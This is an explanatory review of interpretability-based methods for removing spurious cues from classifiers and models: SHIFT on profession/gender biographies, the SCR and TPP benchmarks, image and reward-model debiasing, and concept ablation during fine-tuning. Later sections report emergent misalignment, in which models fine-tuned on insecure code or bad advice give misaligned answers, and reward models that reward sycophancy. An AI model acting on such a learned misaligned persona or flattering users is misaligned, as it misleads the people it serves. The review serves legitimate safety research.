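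Some independent evidence suggests that people can interpret these features. Volunteers rated the features with the largest effects on this task at 81.5 out of 100 for interpretability, against 52.8 for random SAE features and 36.0 for the neurons with the largest effects. The volunteers were machine learning researchers interested in AI safety, so they aren't typical readers. They also rated whether a feature made sense, not whether it was relevant to telling professors from nurses. A high score is also less impressive for a feature that just detects the word "she".

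Marks and colleagues then set the 55 features to zero. In the optional fourth step, they retrained only the linear classifier, using the ablated model's activations on the same examples of male professors and female nurses.

### The results

The scores below are percentages on the balanced test set, which has equal numbers of all four groups. The ideal gender score on this set is 50%.

| Method | Worst group: Pythia-70M | Worst group: Gemma-2-2B | Profession: Pythia-70M | Profession: Gemma-2-2B | Gender: Pythia-70M | Gender: Gemma-2-2B |
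|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 24.4 | 18.2 | 61.9 | 67.7 | 87.4 | 81.9 |
| Random features ablated | 24.4 | 18.0 | 61.8 | 67.3 | 87.5 | 82.3 |
| Neuron skyline | 41.5 | 5.6 | 75.5 | 65.1 | 73.2 | 84.3 |
| Feature skyline | 62.9 | 56.7 | 88.5 | 80.8 | 54.3 | 53.7 |
| Concept bottleneck probing | 67.7 | 86.7 | 83.3 | 90.2 | 60.1 | 50.1 |
| SHIFT | 76.0 | 50.0 | 88.5 | 76.0 | 54.0 | 51.5 |
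| SHIFT with retraining | 89.0 | 92.9 | 93.1 | 95.0 | 52.0 | 52.4 |
| Oracle | 91.9 | 93.1 | 93.0 | 95.0 | 49.4 | 50.6 |

Marks and colleagues trained the *oracle* classifier on balanced data with correct profession labels, which SHIFT doesn't have access to. On their project page, they claim that SHIFT performs as well as the oracle. This is true for average accuracy after retraining, but the retrained Pythia classifier is still about three points below the oracle on the worst group. Without error bars, it's hard to know whether that gap is meaningful.

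I would be easy to assume that retraining on the ambiguous data must bring the problem back.

A new linear classifier trained on the same data could still learn to use any gender information that survives the ablation, including whatever remains in the SAEs' error terms. After retraining, the gender score fell slightly on Pythia-70M, from 54.0% to 52.0%, and rose by less than a point on Gemma-2-2B. The ablation evidently removed enough of the gender information to keep the new classifier from relying on it again. This is probably the most informative result in the experiment, because retraining could easily have raised the gender score.

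The comparisons with other interventions are less decisive. Ablating the same number of random SAE features had almost no effect, which rules out that any small ablation would have helped. But on a sample of 512 tokens, only 12% to 45% of the features in each of the SAEs in Pythia's layers were active at least once, so most of the random features probably did nothing on the biographies. A harder control would remove random features from the circuit itself. SHIFT removed 55 of the circuit's 67 features on Pythia-70M and 43 of 46 on Gemma-2-2B, so this control would help show how much of the gain depended on a person choosing which few to keep.

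The two *skylines* use information that isn't available to SHIFT. For the feature skyline, Marks and colleagues used the balanced set to find the features in the circuit that contributed most to predicting gender, then ablated the same number as SHIFT had (55 or 43). On Pythia-70M this matched SHIFT's average accuracy but did 13 points worse on the worst group, so the skyline isn't an upper limit. It ranks features only by their effect on gender, while a person reading the features can also consider whether removing them would hurt profession classification. On Gemma-2-2B, the skyline did better than the human choice.

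The neuron skyline does the same with neurons, setting them to their average values. Marks and colleagues had planned to run SHIFT itself on neurons but gave up because they could interpret essentially none of them. Even with the balanced set to guide the choice, ablating 55 neurons left accuracy on Pythia's worst group at 41.5%, and on Gemma-2-2B it made the classifier worse than before. Their explanation is that the neurons most involved in predicting gender also help to predict profession. This fits other researchers' findings about neurons, but comparing equal numbers of neurons and features isn't quite fair. In the grammar experiments, accounting for the same behaviour took far more neurons than features, so 55 neurons may be too few.

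### Concept bottlenecks and the larger model

Concept bottleneck probing is the only serious alternative to SHIFT in the table. Marks and colleagues chose 20 keywords related to the two professions, such as "hospital", "triage", "tenure" and "dissertation", and took the model's internal vector for each. They then measured each biography's similarity to each of these vectors and trained a linear classifier on those 20 numbers alone. This method requires researchers to specify the intended signal rather than remove the misleading cue, as they do in SHIFT, and it doesn't need an SAE.

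The bottleneck method involves training a new classifier, so it is most naturally compared with SHIFT after retraining. SHIFT scores 21 points higher on the worst group with Pythia-70M, but only about 6 points higher with Gemma-2-2B. On Pythia-70M, some gender information gets through the bottleneck, perhaps because the model's vector for a word like "nurse" already carries a female association. If the gap kept shrinking in larger models, a list of 20 words would be hard to beat, but two models are far too few to establish a trend.

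The Gemma-2-2B results also show that the fourth step, retraining, is sometimes necessary. Ablation alone lowered the gender score to 51.5%, but the classifier still mislabeled half of the worst group. Marks and colleagues attribute this to damage from the ablation, and retraining repaired it.

Marks and colleagues started from an unusually bad Gemma-2-2B classifier. Many layers did equally well on the ambiguous data, so they used the balanced set to pick the layer where the uncorrected classifier generalized worst, which left the most room for improvement. They disclose this choice, and they didn't use the balanced set to tune SHIFT. Karvonen and colleagues trained their own classifiers on the same two groups and found that those on Gemma-2-2B mostly picked up profession, matching it 86% of the time and gender 64%. How much a classifier relied on gender also depended on training details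 such as the batch size. A developer using Gemma-2-2B might therefore have had a much smaller problem to fix.

### Deleting the words

None of the methods in the table changes the text of the biographies. Tim Hua, who re-ran the Pythia-70M experiment, argued that changing the text is the obvious thing to try and that it makes the SAEs unnecessary here.

He first looked at where the 55 features were. Ten came from the SAE on the embedding layer, which assigns each token a fixed vector before the rest of the network runs. The network hasn't yet combined information across tokens at that point, so a feature there can only reflect which token is present, and ablating one for "she" is close to deleting the word from the text.

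Hua then ablated the ten embedding features and the other 45 separately. He also deleted pronouns and gendered titles from the biographies and trained a new classifier on the edited text, still using only male professors and female nurses.

| Removed | Classifier | Profession | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Original | 61.9 | 24.4 |
| All 55 features | Original | 88.5 | 76.0 |
| 10 embedding features | Original | 85.6 | 72.3 |
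| 45 other features | Original | 84 | 58.5 |
| All 55 features | Retrained, layer 4 | 93.1 | 89.0 |
| Gendered words | Trained on edited text, layer 1 | 93.7 | 89.2 |

The ten embedding features alone produce more than 90% of SHIFT's improvement on the worst group. The other 45 also help a good deal on their own, but the two gains overlap heavily, as one would expect if the later features mostly carry forward information from the same words.

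Karvonen and colleagues had already found a similar pattern. In their version of the experiment, accuracy rose from 59% to 86% when they ablated only the embedding features, to 84% when they ablated only the later features, and to 88% when they ablated both. They also reached 90% by replacing the original 16 SAEs with a single SAE at layer 4, of a newer type called TopK. So SHIFT doesn't have to intervene at the embedding. But a feature at layer 4 can still detect particular words, since the residual stream carries information about each word forward through the network.

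Deleting words matches SHIFT with retraining almost exactly and uses a tiny fraction of the compute. (Marks and colleagues trained each of their Pythia SAEs on about 2 billion tokens.) But that is Hua's best result, from a classifier at layer 1. At layer 4, the layer Marks and colleagues used, deleting words gave only 86.5%, which is below SHIFT even without retraining. This is possibly because he left first names in the text, and a deeper layer may make the gender of a name easier to read. Someone with only the ambiguous data would also need a reason to choose layer 1 in advance. So it is a little too strong to say that deleting words works just as well as SHIFT, though SHIFT isn't clearly better either.

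Hua's more damaging result is that the task hardly needs a language model. He averaged a different model's embeddings of all the words in each biography and trained a classifier on the averages, which contain no information about word order or context. When he deleted gendered words from the biased training set, this classifier scored 92.7% on the balanced set. A classifier trained on balanced data with those words left in scored 89%, though he notes that the random seed may explain which of the two did better. If single words are enough to identify both the cue and the intended signal, the experiment can't show whether SHIFT would work on a concept that a model has to compute from context.

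### Marks's reply

Marks agreed that a simpler method can match SHIFT on this task when given the same resources. But he still counts the experiment as evidence for SHIFT, because the ablation's removal of gender was thorough enough to survive retraining.

Marks was more critical of a defence he expected others to make, which is that deleting words works here but will fail on subtler cues, whereas there is no reason to expect SHIFT to fail on them. He found the claim about SHIFT shaky. SHIFT may have worked on the biographies only because ablating those features amounts to deleting gendered words, and if so, it could fail in the same cases where deletion fails.

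Marks called the ablations that left the embedding alone "very weak evidence" that SHIFT would work more generally. These include the whole Gemma-2-2B experiment, which used no embedding SAE. His assessment seems about right. The ablations show that SHIFT can remove gender information later in the network, but that information still came from a handful of obvious words.

Marks also mentioned, as a lesser point, that SHIFT can expose a cue nobody had noticed, while deleting words requires knowing what to delete. The biography experiment didn't test this, because the researchers had put the gender cue there themselves. A fairer trial would give the features to someone who didn't know what was wrong with the data, and would include a simple baseline, such as a list of the words whose frequency differs most between the two classes. On these biographies, "he" and "she" would surely be near the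 top of that list, and a person could cross them out as easily as they could reject an SAE feature.

Hua concluded that this dataset is a bad test of SHIFT, not that SHIFT is a bad method. He suggested trying it on a classifier that detects deception, where the intended signal is not tied to particular words, and said that an improvement there would be conclusive proof that SHIFT is useful. Marks suggested a more modest next step, comparing SHIFT with word deletion on Amazon product reviews, where the two properties are sentiment and product category. Sentiment often depends on how words combine, as in "not as good as I'd hoped", so a list of words to delete would be longer and miss more, though deletion might still work fairly well.

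## Benchmarks and image-model tests of feature removal

Karvonen and colleagues had already tried feature removal on Amazon reviews, though without word deletion as a comparison. They wanted to measure the quality of an SAE, not to find the best way to correct a classifier. They based their measure on SHIFT because, if an SAE separates two concepts cleanly, ablating the features for one should leave the other intact. Their benchmark, Spurious Correlation Removal (SCR), uses a language model instead of a person to read the features.

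### From a method to a score

SCR begins with a linear classifier trained on data in which two properties always coincide, such as profession and gender. It ranks the SAE's features by how much each one contributes to the classifier's decisions:

I = (v · P)(ā₊ − ā₋)

Here v is the feature's direction, P is the classifier's weight vector, and ā₊ and ā₋ are the feature's average strengths in the two classes. A feature with the same average strength in both classes scores zero, however strongly the classifier responds to it.

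The judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then receives five passages that activate each top-ranked feature and five words that the feature makes more likely. It rates the feature's relation to each concept from 0 to 4, and SCR ablates the features it rates as unrelated to the intended concept. Karvonen and colleagues labelled 60 examples by hand and adjusted the judge's prompt where its ratings disagreed with their labels. Agreement was then only moderate, with a Cohen's kappa (0 is chance and 1 is perfect) of 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession. The judge still tended to miss real connections.

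The final score is the share of the possible improvement that the ablation achieves:

S = (A_ablated − A_original) / (A_oracle − A_original)

All three terms are accuracies on a balanced test set, and the oracle is a classifier trained directly on the intended label. In the original experiment on Pythia-70M, SHIFT raised profession accuracy from 61.9% to 88.5%, and the oracle reached 93.0%. These accuracies would give a score of 26.6 / 31.1, or about 0.86.

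Because the SCR formula uses average accuracy, the score can rise only slightly when worst-group accuracy improves a lot. Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024), in *Decoding Dark Matter*, repeated the Pythia experiment with "specialized" SAEs. They used five biographies as a query to retrieve 8 million tokens of related text from the Pile, then trained the existing SAEs further on that text to learn rarer features. Worst-group accuracy after ablation rose from 76.0% to 88.5%, but the SCR score would rise only from 0.86 to 0.91.

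| Remedy on Pythia-70M | Profession accuracy | Worst group | Score by the SCR formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9 | 24.4 | 0 |
| Concept bottleneck probing | 83.3 | 67.7 | 0.69 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 76.0 | 0.86 |
| SHIFT, specialized SAEs | 90.2 | 88.5 | 0.91 |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1 | 89.0 | 1.00 |
| SHIFT with retraining, specialized SAEs | 93.4 | 89.5 | 1.01 |
| Word deletion, classifier at layer 1 | 93.7 | 89.2 | 1.02 |
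| Oracle | 93.0 | 91.9 | 1 |

Some of the 12.5-point gain may come from extra labels rather than from the kind of SAE. Muhamed and colleagues chose features automatically, using gender labels from the balanced set, and chose how many to ablate by profession accuracy on held-out data. But their figures for ordinary SAEs are identical to the ones Marks and colleagues got with a human judge. After retraining, the gain shrinks to half a point.

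In a more useful test, Muhamed and colleagues also cut the ordinary SAEs down to an eighth of their features. SHIFT then reached only 48.6% accuracy on the worst group. Retraining raised this to 57.1%, but the classifier's predictions still matched gender 68.8% of the time. So SHIFT can fail badly when the dictionary lacks the right features, and retraining doesn't fix the problem. Further training on the retrieved text recovered most of the lost accuracy, raising the worst group to 78.8% before retraining and 88.5% after.

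The word-deletion row shows that the SCR formula can score any remedy, with or without an SAE, although that row's score is approximate because the original classifier and the oracle were at a different layer. But Karvonen and colleagues used SCR only to compare SAEs. An SAE developer can use their scores to judge which dictionary isolates gender better, but someone with a biased classifier can't use them to decide whether to train an SAE at all.

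### Results on two language models

In the SCR experiments, the best SAE for Pythia-70M raised profession accuracy from 72% to 91% for professors and nurses, and from 63% to 88% for architects and journalists. On Gemma-2-2B, the classifiers already relied mostly on profession, so Karvonen and colleagues reversed the task. They ablated profession features and measured success by gender accuracy, which rose from 64% to 83% for professors and nurses, and from 69% to 94% for architects and journalists.

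This is a reasonable test of whether an SAE separates the two concepts, but nobody would want the resulting classifier. The figures come from the best SAE for each pair, and the researchers chose pairs of classes where the classifier was at least 60% accurate on both properties. That choice leaves room for improvement and makes it easier to tell SAEs apart, but it also makes the benchmark unrepresentative of the classifiers developers are likely to have.

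Two newer types of SAE, TopK and JumpReLU, did better than the standard type, and both did best when roughly 20 to 100 features were active at a time. On average, the SAEs reached 85% of their final score after a tenth of their training.

Scores with and without the judge's filter had a correlation of 0.81, so the faster version without a judge ranks SAEs in much the same order. However, like the feature skyline, that version needs disambiguating data to choose the features. The correlation also doesn't show that a language model could replace the person in SHIFT, since a judge could discard many useful features from every SAE without changing the order of the SAEs.

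For the Amazon reviews, Karvonen and colleagues combined sentiment with pairs of product categories, such as books and CDs or software and electronics. They tested only Gemma-2-2B, because classifiers on Pythia-70M were poor at identifying the category. The results followed the same general pattern as with the biographies. This makes it less likely that SCR depends on gendered pronouns, but words like "book" and "album" are also easy to delete.

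Another result in their appendix bears on the word-deletion critique. Ablating features only in layers 3 and 4 of Pythia-70M raised profession accuracy from 59% to 81%, compared with 86% when only the embedding features were ablated.

### Targeted Probe Perturbation and the reliability of both scores

SCR needs a dataset with two labels per example. Targeted Probe Perturbation (TPP), which Karvonen and colleagues introduced alongside it, needs only one label with several classes, such as a set of professions. It trains a separate classifier for each class, ablates the features that matter most to one of them, and compares the damage:

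TPP ≈ (accuracy lost by the targeted classifier) − (accuracy lost by the others)

If ablating the "nurse" features lowers the nurse classifier's accuracy by 25 points and the others' by 1 point, the TPP score is 0.24. If every classifier loses 25 points, the score is zero, because the ablation has damaged the model in general. On TPP too, TopK and JumpReLU SAEs scored higher than standard SAEs. But without the judge, an SAE with random weights also did fairly well, even though it wasn't sparse: about 9,000 of its features were active at once, far more than the 2,304 numbers in the activation.

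Karvonen and Rager later led *SAEBench* (2025), which became the standard evaluation suite for SAEs. Its measures include SCR, TPP, how well a few features can predict a labelled property, and how well a language model can describe what activates a feature. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026), Chanin audited six of the suite's measures and concluded that researchers should stop using SCR and TPP.

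One problem is that the scores are noisy. Chanin scored the same SAE five times with different random seeds. With 50 features ablated, its average TPP score was 0.094, and two SAEs would have to differ by 0.083 to be reliably distinguished from a single run of each. SCR was steadier. With 10 features ablated, the average score was 0.174 and the required difference was 0.031. But when Chanin trained four close variants of one design from three seeds each, a different variant had the highest SCR score for each seed.

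The scores also sometimes fell as the SAEs trained. With 500 features ablated, both SCR and TPP fell, and even with 10 ablated, SCR fell for two of four SAEs. Karvonen and colleagues had found the opposite, but they stopped training at 200 million tokens and ablated at most 50 features, while Chanin trained for 1.5 billion tokens.

The test most damaging to SCR used artificial activations built from a known dictionary of 16,384 features, so Chanin could construct a perfect SAE for the first 4,096 of them. SCR ranked this SAE below 11 of the 35 trained ones. Across the trained SAEs, SCR's rank correlation with true quality was 0.65 when 10 features were ablated and −0.64 with 500.

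A possible explanation is that SCR always ablates a fixed number of features. If a perfect dictionary has a single feature for the cue, ablating ten features also removes nine that represent something else, while a worse dictionary may spread the cue over all ten. In that case, the audit is evidence against SCR as a measure of SAE quality but not against feature removal. An SCR score still reflects a real change in accuracy, but that change depends on how the researcher chose the features as well as on the SAE. The large gap between standard and TopK SAEs may well be real, but small differences between similar designs are probably weak evidence that one is better.

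### Image classifiers

Several studies of image models compare feature removal with other remedies. Ahsan, Tawadros and colleagues presented a simple version in *Weakly Supervised Shortcut Learning Mitigation Using Sparse Autoencoders* (ESANN conference, April 2026). They fine-tuned two standard image networks, AlexNet and ResNet50, and trained an SAE on the second-to-last layer of each. They then used a small set of labelled images to find the features most correlated with the spurious cue and set the top 1% to zero, without changing the classifier.

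The two datasets were Waterbirds and ISIC, a collection of skin-lesion photographs in which half of the benign examples but 0.5% of the malignant ones include a coloured bandage. The baselines were last-layer retraining and group subsampling, which trains on equal numbers of images from each group. The table gives worst-group accuracy with 25 and with 200 labelled images per group.

| Dataset and network | Uncorrected | SAE, 25 | Last layer, 25 | Subsampling, 25 | SAE, 200 | Last layer, 200 | Subsampling, 200 |
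|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISIC, AlexNet | 38.6 | 52.8 | 47.0 | 45.2 | 58.9 | 66.1 | 66.5 |
| ISIC, ResNet50 | 33.5 | 74.9 | 20.6 | 27.7 | 74.8 | 73.0 | 58.1 |
| Waterbirds, AlexNet | 20.2 | 41.2 | 58.4 | 53.1 | 50.3 | 57.0 | 72.1 |
| Waterbirds, ResNet50 | 67.9 | 83.3 | 78.4 | 59.0 | 83.6 | 83.4 | 76.2 |

With 25 labels per group, the SAE does better than last-layer retraining in three of the four cases. The gap is more than 47 points on ISIC with ResNet50, where last-layer retraining makes the network worse than leaving it alone. With 200 labels, the SAE does clearly worse on both AlexNet networks and about as well on both ResNet50 networks. These results fit the idea that finding a cue takes fewer labels than fitting a new classifier, provided the SAE has features for the cue.

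Ahsan and colleagues also tried using labels from only one class, such as waterbirds on land and on water. This barely changed the results on ResNet50, so a developer could do without labelled examples of the other class. But waterbirds on land are still disambiguating data, which the professor–nurse set lacks, so this wouldn't work there.

Oddly, accuracy in their graph for ResNet50 on Waterbirds stays high until they have muted more than 70% of the SAE's features. They see this as an advantage, since it means the exact number muted hardly matters. It also suggests that the classifier needs few of those features, so a control that mutes random features would help show how much it matters which features are muted.

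### Image-text models

CLIP and similar models can classify images without task-specific training. CLIP turns an image and several candidate captions, such as "a photo of a celebrity with blonde hair", into vectors and picks the caption whose vector is closest to the image's. Any spurious cue the model relies on when used this way must come from its original training data, not from fine-tuning.

Yalavarthi, Ratha and Govindaraju (2026), in *Label-Free Mitigation of Spurious Correlations in VLMs Using Sparse Autoencoders*, correct such models with a method called DIAL, which uses no labelled images. The user names the cue in words, for example "male" and "female". DIAL then:

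1. flags images that seem likely to be misclassified, because they lie far from the centre of their predicted class or disagree with their nearest neighbours;
2. finds the SAE features that match the named cue, with a score adapted from SCR;
3. projects the space spanned by those features out of the flagged images' vectors.

A variant called DIAL+ doesn't need the name of the cue. It looks for features whose removal most often changes the predictions for flagged images, so it tries to discover the cue, a step Marks considered less certain than removal.

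The most similar methods also edit CLIP's vectors, but without an SAE. TIE shifts each image's vector along a direction computed from captions that describe the cue, and it needs a cue label for each image. TIE* is a version that does not need those labels. Orth-Cali removes the cue's direction by projection. The table shows worst-group accuracy for the larger CLIP model unless stated otherwise.

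| Dataset | Uncorrected | DIAL | DIAL+ | TIE | TIE* | Orth-Cali |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 73.4 | 85.2 | 85.2 | 84.6 | 84.6 | 77.7 |
| Waterbirds | 31.9 | 68.7 | 69.2 | 78.8 | 61.6 | 58.6 |
| Waterbirds, smaller model | 41.4 | 52.8 | 42.3 | 71.4 | 61.2 | 55.0 |
| FMOW (satellite images) | 18.1 | 19.9 | 19.2 | 20.2 | 19.8 | 19.5 |
| ISIC | 42.2 | 68.4 | 65.5 | 65.9 | 61.1 | 21.4 |
| COVID-19 (chest X-rays) | 44.8 | 48.3 | 48.3 | 52.2 | 50.2 | 44.8 |

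Yalavarthi and colleagues claim that their method consistently matches or beats existing baselines. That is true for CelebA and ISIC, but not for Waterbirds on the smaller model, where all six dedicated remedies they tested beat DIAL, and DIAL+ was barely better than doing nothing. They suggest that "land background" and "water background" are too varied for a short description to capture. The COVID-19 gain, from 44.8% to 48.3%, may be a single image, since 13 and 14 correct answers out of 29 would give those percentages.

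The SAE doesn't consistently beat a direction taken from captions, at least when cue labels are available. But DIAL doesn't need those labels, and it beats TIE* in four of the six rows. Yalavarthi and colleagues also found that projecting the features out worked much better than setting their strengths to zero, even though projection poses a greater risk to legitimate features that overlap with the cue.

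Bărbălau, Păduraru and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Sparse Autoencoders*, also use projection, but with different directions. An SAE's encoder weights detect features, and its decoder weights rebuild the activation from those features. Their method, S&P TopK, makes the input orthogonal to the selected encoder weights instead of editing feature strengths. They report improvements of up to 3.2 times over conventional SAE use on fairness metrics, and up to 1.8 times over the best earlier methods that correct image-text models without retraining. These best-case ratios on fairness metrics can't be compared with the worst-group accuracies above, but they suggest that zeroing features, as SHIFT does, may be a weak way to use an SAE.

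### Reward models

The critique of SHIFT's biography experiment recommended testing harder cues, such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) in a reward model. By 2026 researchers had begun to remove features from reward models, starting with easier cues. In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) targeted a preference for Markdown formatting, such as headings and bold text. They generated 500 pairs of answers with the same wording, one formatted and one plain, and picked the ten SAE features that responded most strongly and consistently to the formatting. They then zeroed those features while the reward model scored new answers.

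The main test was the hard part of the RM-Bench benchmark, which pairs a correct plain answer with an incorrect formatted one. Across six Llama-based reward models, average accuracy on these pairs rose by 7.3 points, from 46.2% to 53.5%. It fell by 5.1 points on easy pairs, where the better answer also has the better formatting, and by 1.0 point on pairs with identical formatting, and overall accuracy hardly changed. The loss on easy pairs is expected after removing a shortcut.

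Subtracting the average difference between formatted and plain activations reduced the models to near-random accuracy. Sun and colleagues conclude from this that effective correction requires an SAE, which is too strong a claim. On two of the models, the subtraction raised accuracy above 80% on the hard pairs and lowered it to about 20% on the easy ones, so it had apparently reversed the preference for Markdown. Subtracting a smaller multiple of the difference might have worked better.

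They also don't compare their method with stripping the Markdown from both answers before scoring, although they made their plain versions that way. One of their features detects the double asterisks that mark bold text, so the word-deletion critique applies here too. In a smaller test, they inserted polite phrases such as "glad to help" into 200 incorrect answers. Accuracy fell from 65.5% to 61.0%, and ablation restored it to 66.0%, but deleting a short list of phrases might have done the same.

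Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BiasReducer*, come closer to the harder test. They address length, confidence and sycophancy, among other attributes, and compare their method with two forms of retraining. They train an SAE-like network on the differences between preferred and rejected answers, with one feature reserved for each attribute. Word counts and deliberately lengthened or shortened answers teach the length feature what to track, for example. They then edit only the final weight vector w, which turns the reward model's internal representation into a score:

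w′ = w − λ (w·C / C·C) C

C is the direction in which the representation varies with the attribute. Setting λ to 1 removes that direction from w completely. Liu and colleagues choose λ separately for each attribute, making the edit as strong as possible without losing too much accuracy on ordinary preference data. For a new dataset, the method selects the attributes that most affect the scores, which doesn't require data on which answers people preferred.

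Averaged over five reward models, the edit raised accuracy on the hard part of RM-Bench from 52.5% to 60.8%, while the better retraining baseline reached 56.8%. On a set of human preferences that conflict with style, the edit gained 18.0 points, 13.2 more than that baseline. One model still chose the better answer only 39.7% of the time, up from 22.9%. Liu and colleagues also used an edited reward model to train two small language models. Claude Sonnet 5 judged the trained models' answers less wordy and less sycophantic, but about the same in quality.

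This is good evidence that editing a model's internals can work better than retraining it, but it isn't a test of SHIFT. The researchers named the attributes in advance and supervised the features, so nobody had to recognize an unexpected cue in an SAE's dictionary. None of these reward-model studies tests that step on a cue such as flattery, which a developer can't simply delete from the text. Studies of rival methods sometimes test sycophancy with an easy substitute. For example, *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026), which describes a training-time method, uses the fixed opening "Sure, here is the response:" in its sycophancy test.

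Reward models may also replace a removed cue with the next strongest one. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that corrections for length are most likely to interact with sycophancy and expressed confidence. It also cites evidence that balancing the training data by length lowers overall accuracy and more than doubles the failure rate on prompts where people prefer the longer answer. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, correcting several attributes at once gained 0.9 to 2.3 points more than correcting only the most influential one.

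## Removing or blocking concepts during fine-tuning

SHIFT and the reward-model edits repair a network that has already learned the wrong rule. Concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT), which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, is meant to prevent the network from learning it. Researchers choose directions in the model's activations that represent unwanted concepts, then remove those directions at every step of fine-tuning. The training data is unchanged and still includes the misleading cue.

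### How a projection changes learning

Let h be the activation at some layer and token, and let u be the unit vector for the unwanted concept. During fine-tuning, the network passes on a projected activation in place of h:

h′ = h − (u·h)u

With u = (0.6, 0.8) and h = (2, 1), the dot product u·h is 1.2 + 0.8 = 2, so h′ = (2, 1) − 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6). The dot product of h′ with u is 0.48 − 0.48 = 0, so the activation passed to the next layer has no component along u.

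The projection also changes the gradients. Let g′ be the gradient of the loss with respect to h′, which measures how quickly the loss rises as each number in h′ increases. A small change δ to h changes h′ by only δ − (u·δ)u, since the projection discards the part along u. The gradient with respect to h, which the optimizer uses to adjust the earlier layers, is therefore

g = g′ − (u·g′)u

For g′ = (1, 0), u·g′ is 0.6, and g = (1, 0) − 0.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.64, −0.48), which is also perpendicular to u. Without the projection, the optimizer would adjust the earlier layers partly to reduce the concept (or to increase it, if the gradient had the opposite sign). With the projection, the gradient from this layer doesn't push the concept up or down, but the amount of u in h can still change as a side effect of other changes to the weights.

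Under plain gradient descent, the next layer can't learn to use the concept either. If that layer computes y = Wh′, the gradient for W is the gradient for y multiplied by the transpose of h′. Applying this matrix to u gives zero because h′·u = 0, so a gradient step doesn't change W's response to the concept. In practice this holds only approximately, because Adam rescales the gradient of each weight separately and one of LoRA's added matrices starts from random values. Either can change the response to u.

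A model trained this way has to fit the data without the concept. If the data fit both "give bad medical advice" and "be a malicious character", and u captures the malicious character, then the narrower rule about medical advice should be easier to learn. After training, the developer switches the projection off, and the concept returns to the activations at whatever strength the weights produce. The method works only if fine-tuning hasn't attached any new behaviour to the concept.

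All this matters only if the training data pulls the model along u. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, measured that pull in the open model Qwen2.5-32B. They subtracted the average activation on aligned answers from the average on misaligned ones to get a "persona" direction, then checked how the training loss changed as they moved activations along it. Insecure code gave a slope of −0.52, which means moving towards the persona made the insecure code easier to predict. A random direction gave a slope of about zero. But secure code gave −0.37, so most of the pull seems to come from something the two kinds of code share.

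### What projection experiments have found

Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, write that CAFT's developers reduced emergent misalignment roughly tenfold in the two models they tested, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and Mistral-Small-24B. Drake and Eberstadt, summarizing the same results, also give a tenfold reduction for the Qwen model but only about sixfold for the Mistral model.

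Insecure code has a fairly weak effect on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. When Drake and Eberstadt repeated the original recipe on it, 6.6% of the coherent answers were misaligned. A tenfold reduction would leave fewer than one misaligned answer in a hundred, and distinguishing that reliably from a fivefold reduction would take thousands of answers.

Schreiber and Goldstein object that CAFT requires a separate SAE for each model and a person to interpret the features. The SAE seems to be optional because, according to Drake and Eberstadt, the tenfold reduction came from directions the researchers found with principal component analysis, which requires much less compute. Human inspection is harder to avoid if nobody knows in advance what the unwanted concept is.

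When the unwanted behaviour is known, researchers can compute a direction from examples of it. Drake and Eberstadt did this for their persona direction, then projected it out of a band of late layers while training Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code with LoRA. They tested the model without the projection. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, found the concept before any misaligned model existed. He ran the same answers through Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct twice, once after an instruction that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after an instruction that described the same speaker as careful. Because the answers were identical, the difference in activations reflected only how the speaker was described. The main axes of that difference gave him a small subspace of several directions to project out during fine-tuning on bad advice.

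| Misaligned answers (%) | Qwen2.5-32B, insecure code | Qwen2.5-14B, bad advice |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 4.75 | 27.7 |
| Random direction or subspace projected out | 4.4 | 27.5 |
| Persona direction or subspace projected out | 1.6 | 0.0 |

The two columns come from different questions and judges, so only comparisons within a column mean much. In both experiments a random projection had almost no effect, which is good evidence that the choice of direction matters. The first column is weaker evidence because it rests on one training run per row, and the difference between 1.6% and 4.4% is about 22 answers out of 800. Nadaf's 27.7% and 0.0% are much further apart, and his ordinary fine-tuning figure pools three runs.

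However, his projection also removed the behaviour that the fine-tuning was supposed to teach. The share of in-domain answers that followed the bad advice in the training data fell from 90.2% to zero, which could mean that the projection had simply blocked learning. The model hadn't broken down, since its average coherence score rose from 85.9 to 96.3, and it learned a harmless task fully under the same projection. But Nadaf warns that neither in-domain score is independent evidence, because he read both from the same alignment scale as the main result. Anything that makes answers more aligned in general will lower the score for bad advice and raise the score for good advice.

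He suggests that giving reckless advice in one field may itself be part of the reckless character he removed. If so, there may be no way to delete the whole character and keep the bad advice. In most applications nobody would want to keep that advice, but the result is more worrying when a task's intended signal and the unwanted concept overlap and only one is harmful.

Drake and Eberstadt removed a single direction, which seems to have done less damage. Their model still wrote insecure code about as often as one trained with a random direction removed, at around 8% to 10% in both cases, and they conclude that it retained the skill. But they report 27.8% for ordinary fine-tuning, measured as a share of coherent code. If all three figures measure the same thing, removing either direction made insecure code much less common.

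Projecting the concept out after training is less effective than during it. Nadaf removed the same subspace from a model that had finished fine-tuning on bad advice, and misalignment fell by only 36% (margin of error 17% to 52%). Drake and Eberstadt ablated a finished model's own persona direction in its most sensitive layers, which cut misalignment from 21.4% to 9.8%. Ablating it in every layer cut the rate to 3.1% but made the answers less coherent. A finished model may have spread the behaviour over more directions than it would have needed at the start, but the weaker result could also be because projecting at a few layers has limited effect.

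Drake and Eberstadt caution that removing a persona direction can backfire with openly harmful data, such as bad medical advice. They base this on a steering experiment that subtracted a fixed amount of the direction instead of projecting it out. Nadaf used projection with openly harmful advice and saw no such effect, so the warning may apply only to steering.

### Whether changing the gradients is enough

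In the derivation above, the projection both hides the concept from later layers and removes part of the gradient. Nadaf helped to separate these effects by leaving the activations alone and removing the same subspace from the weight gradients, so that the matrices that write into the model's activations couldn't learn to write more of the concept. This filter had no effect on misalignment (26.6%, against 26.7% without it).

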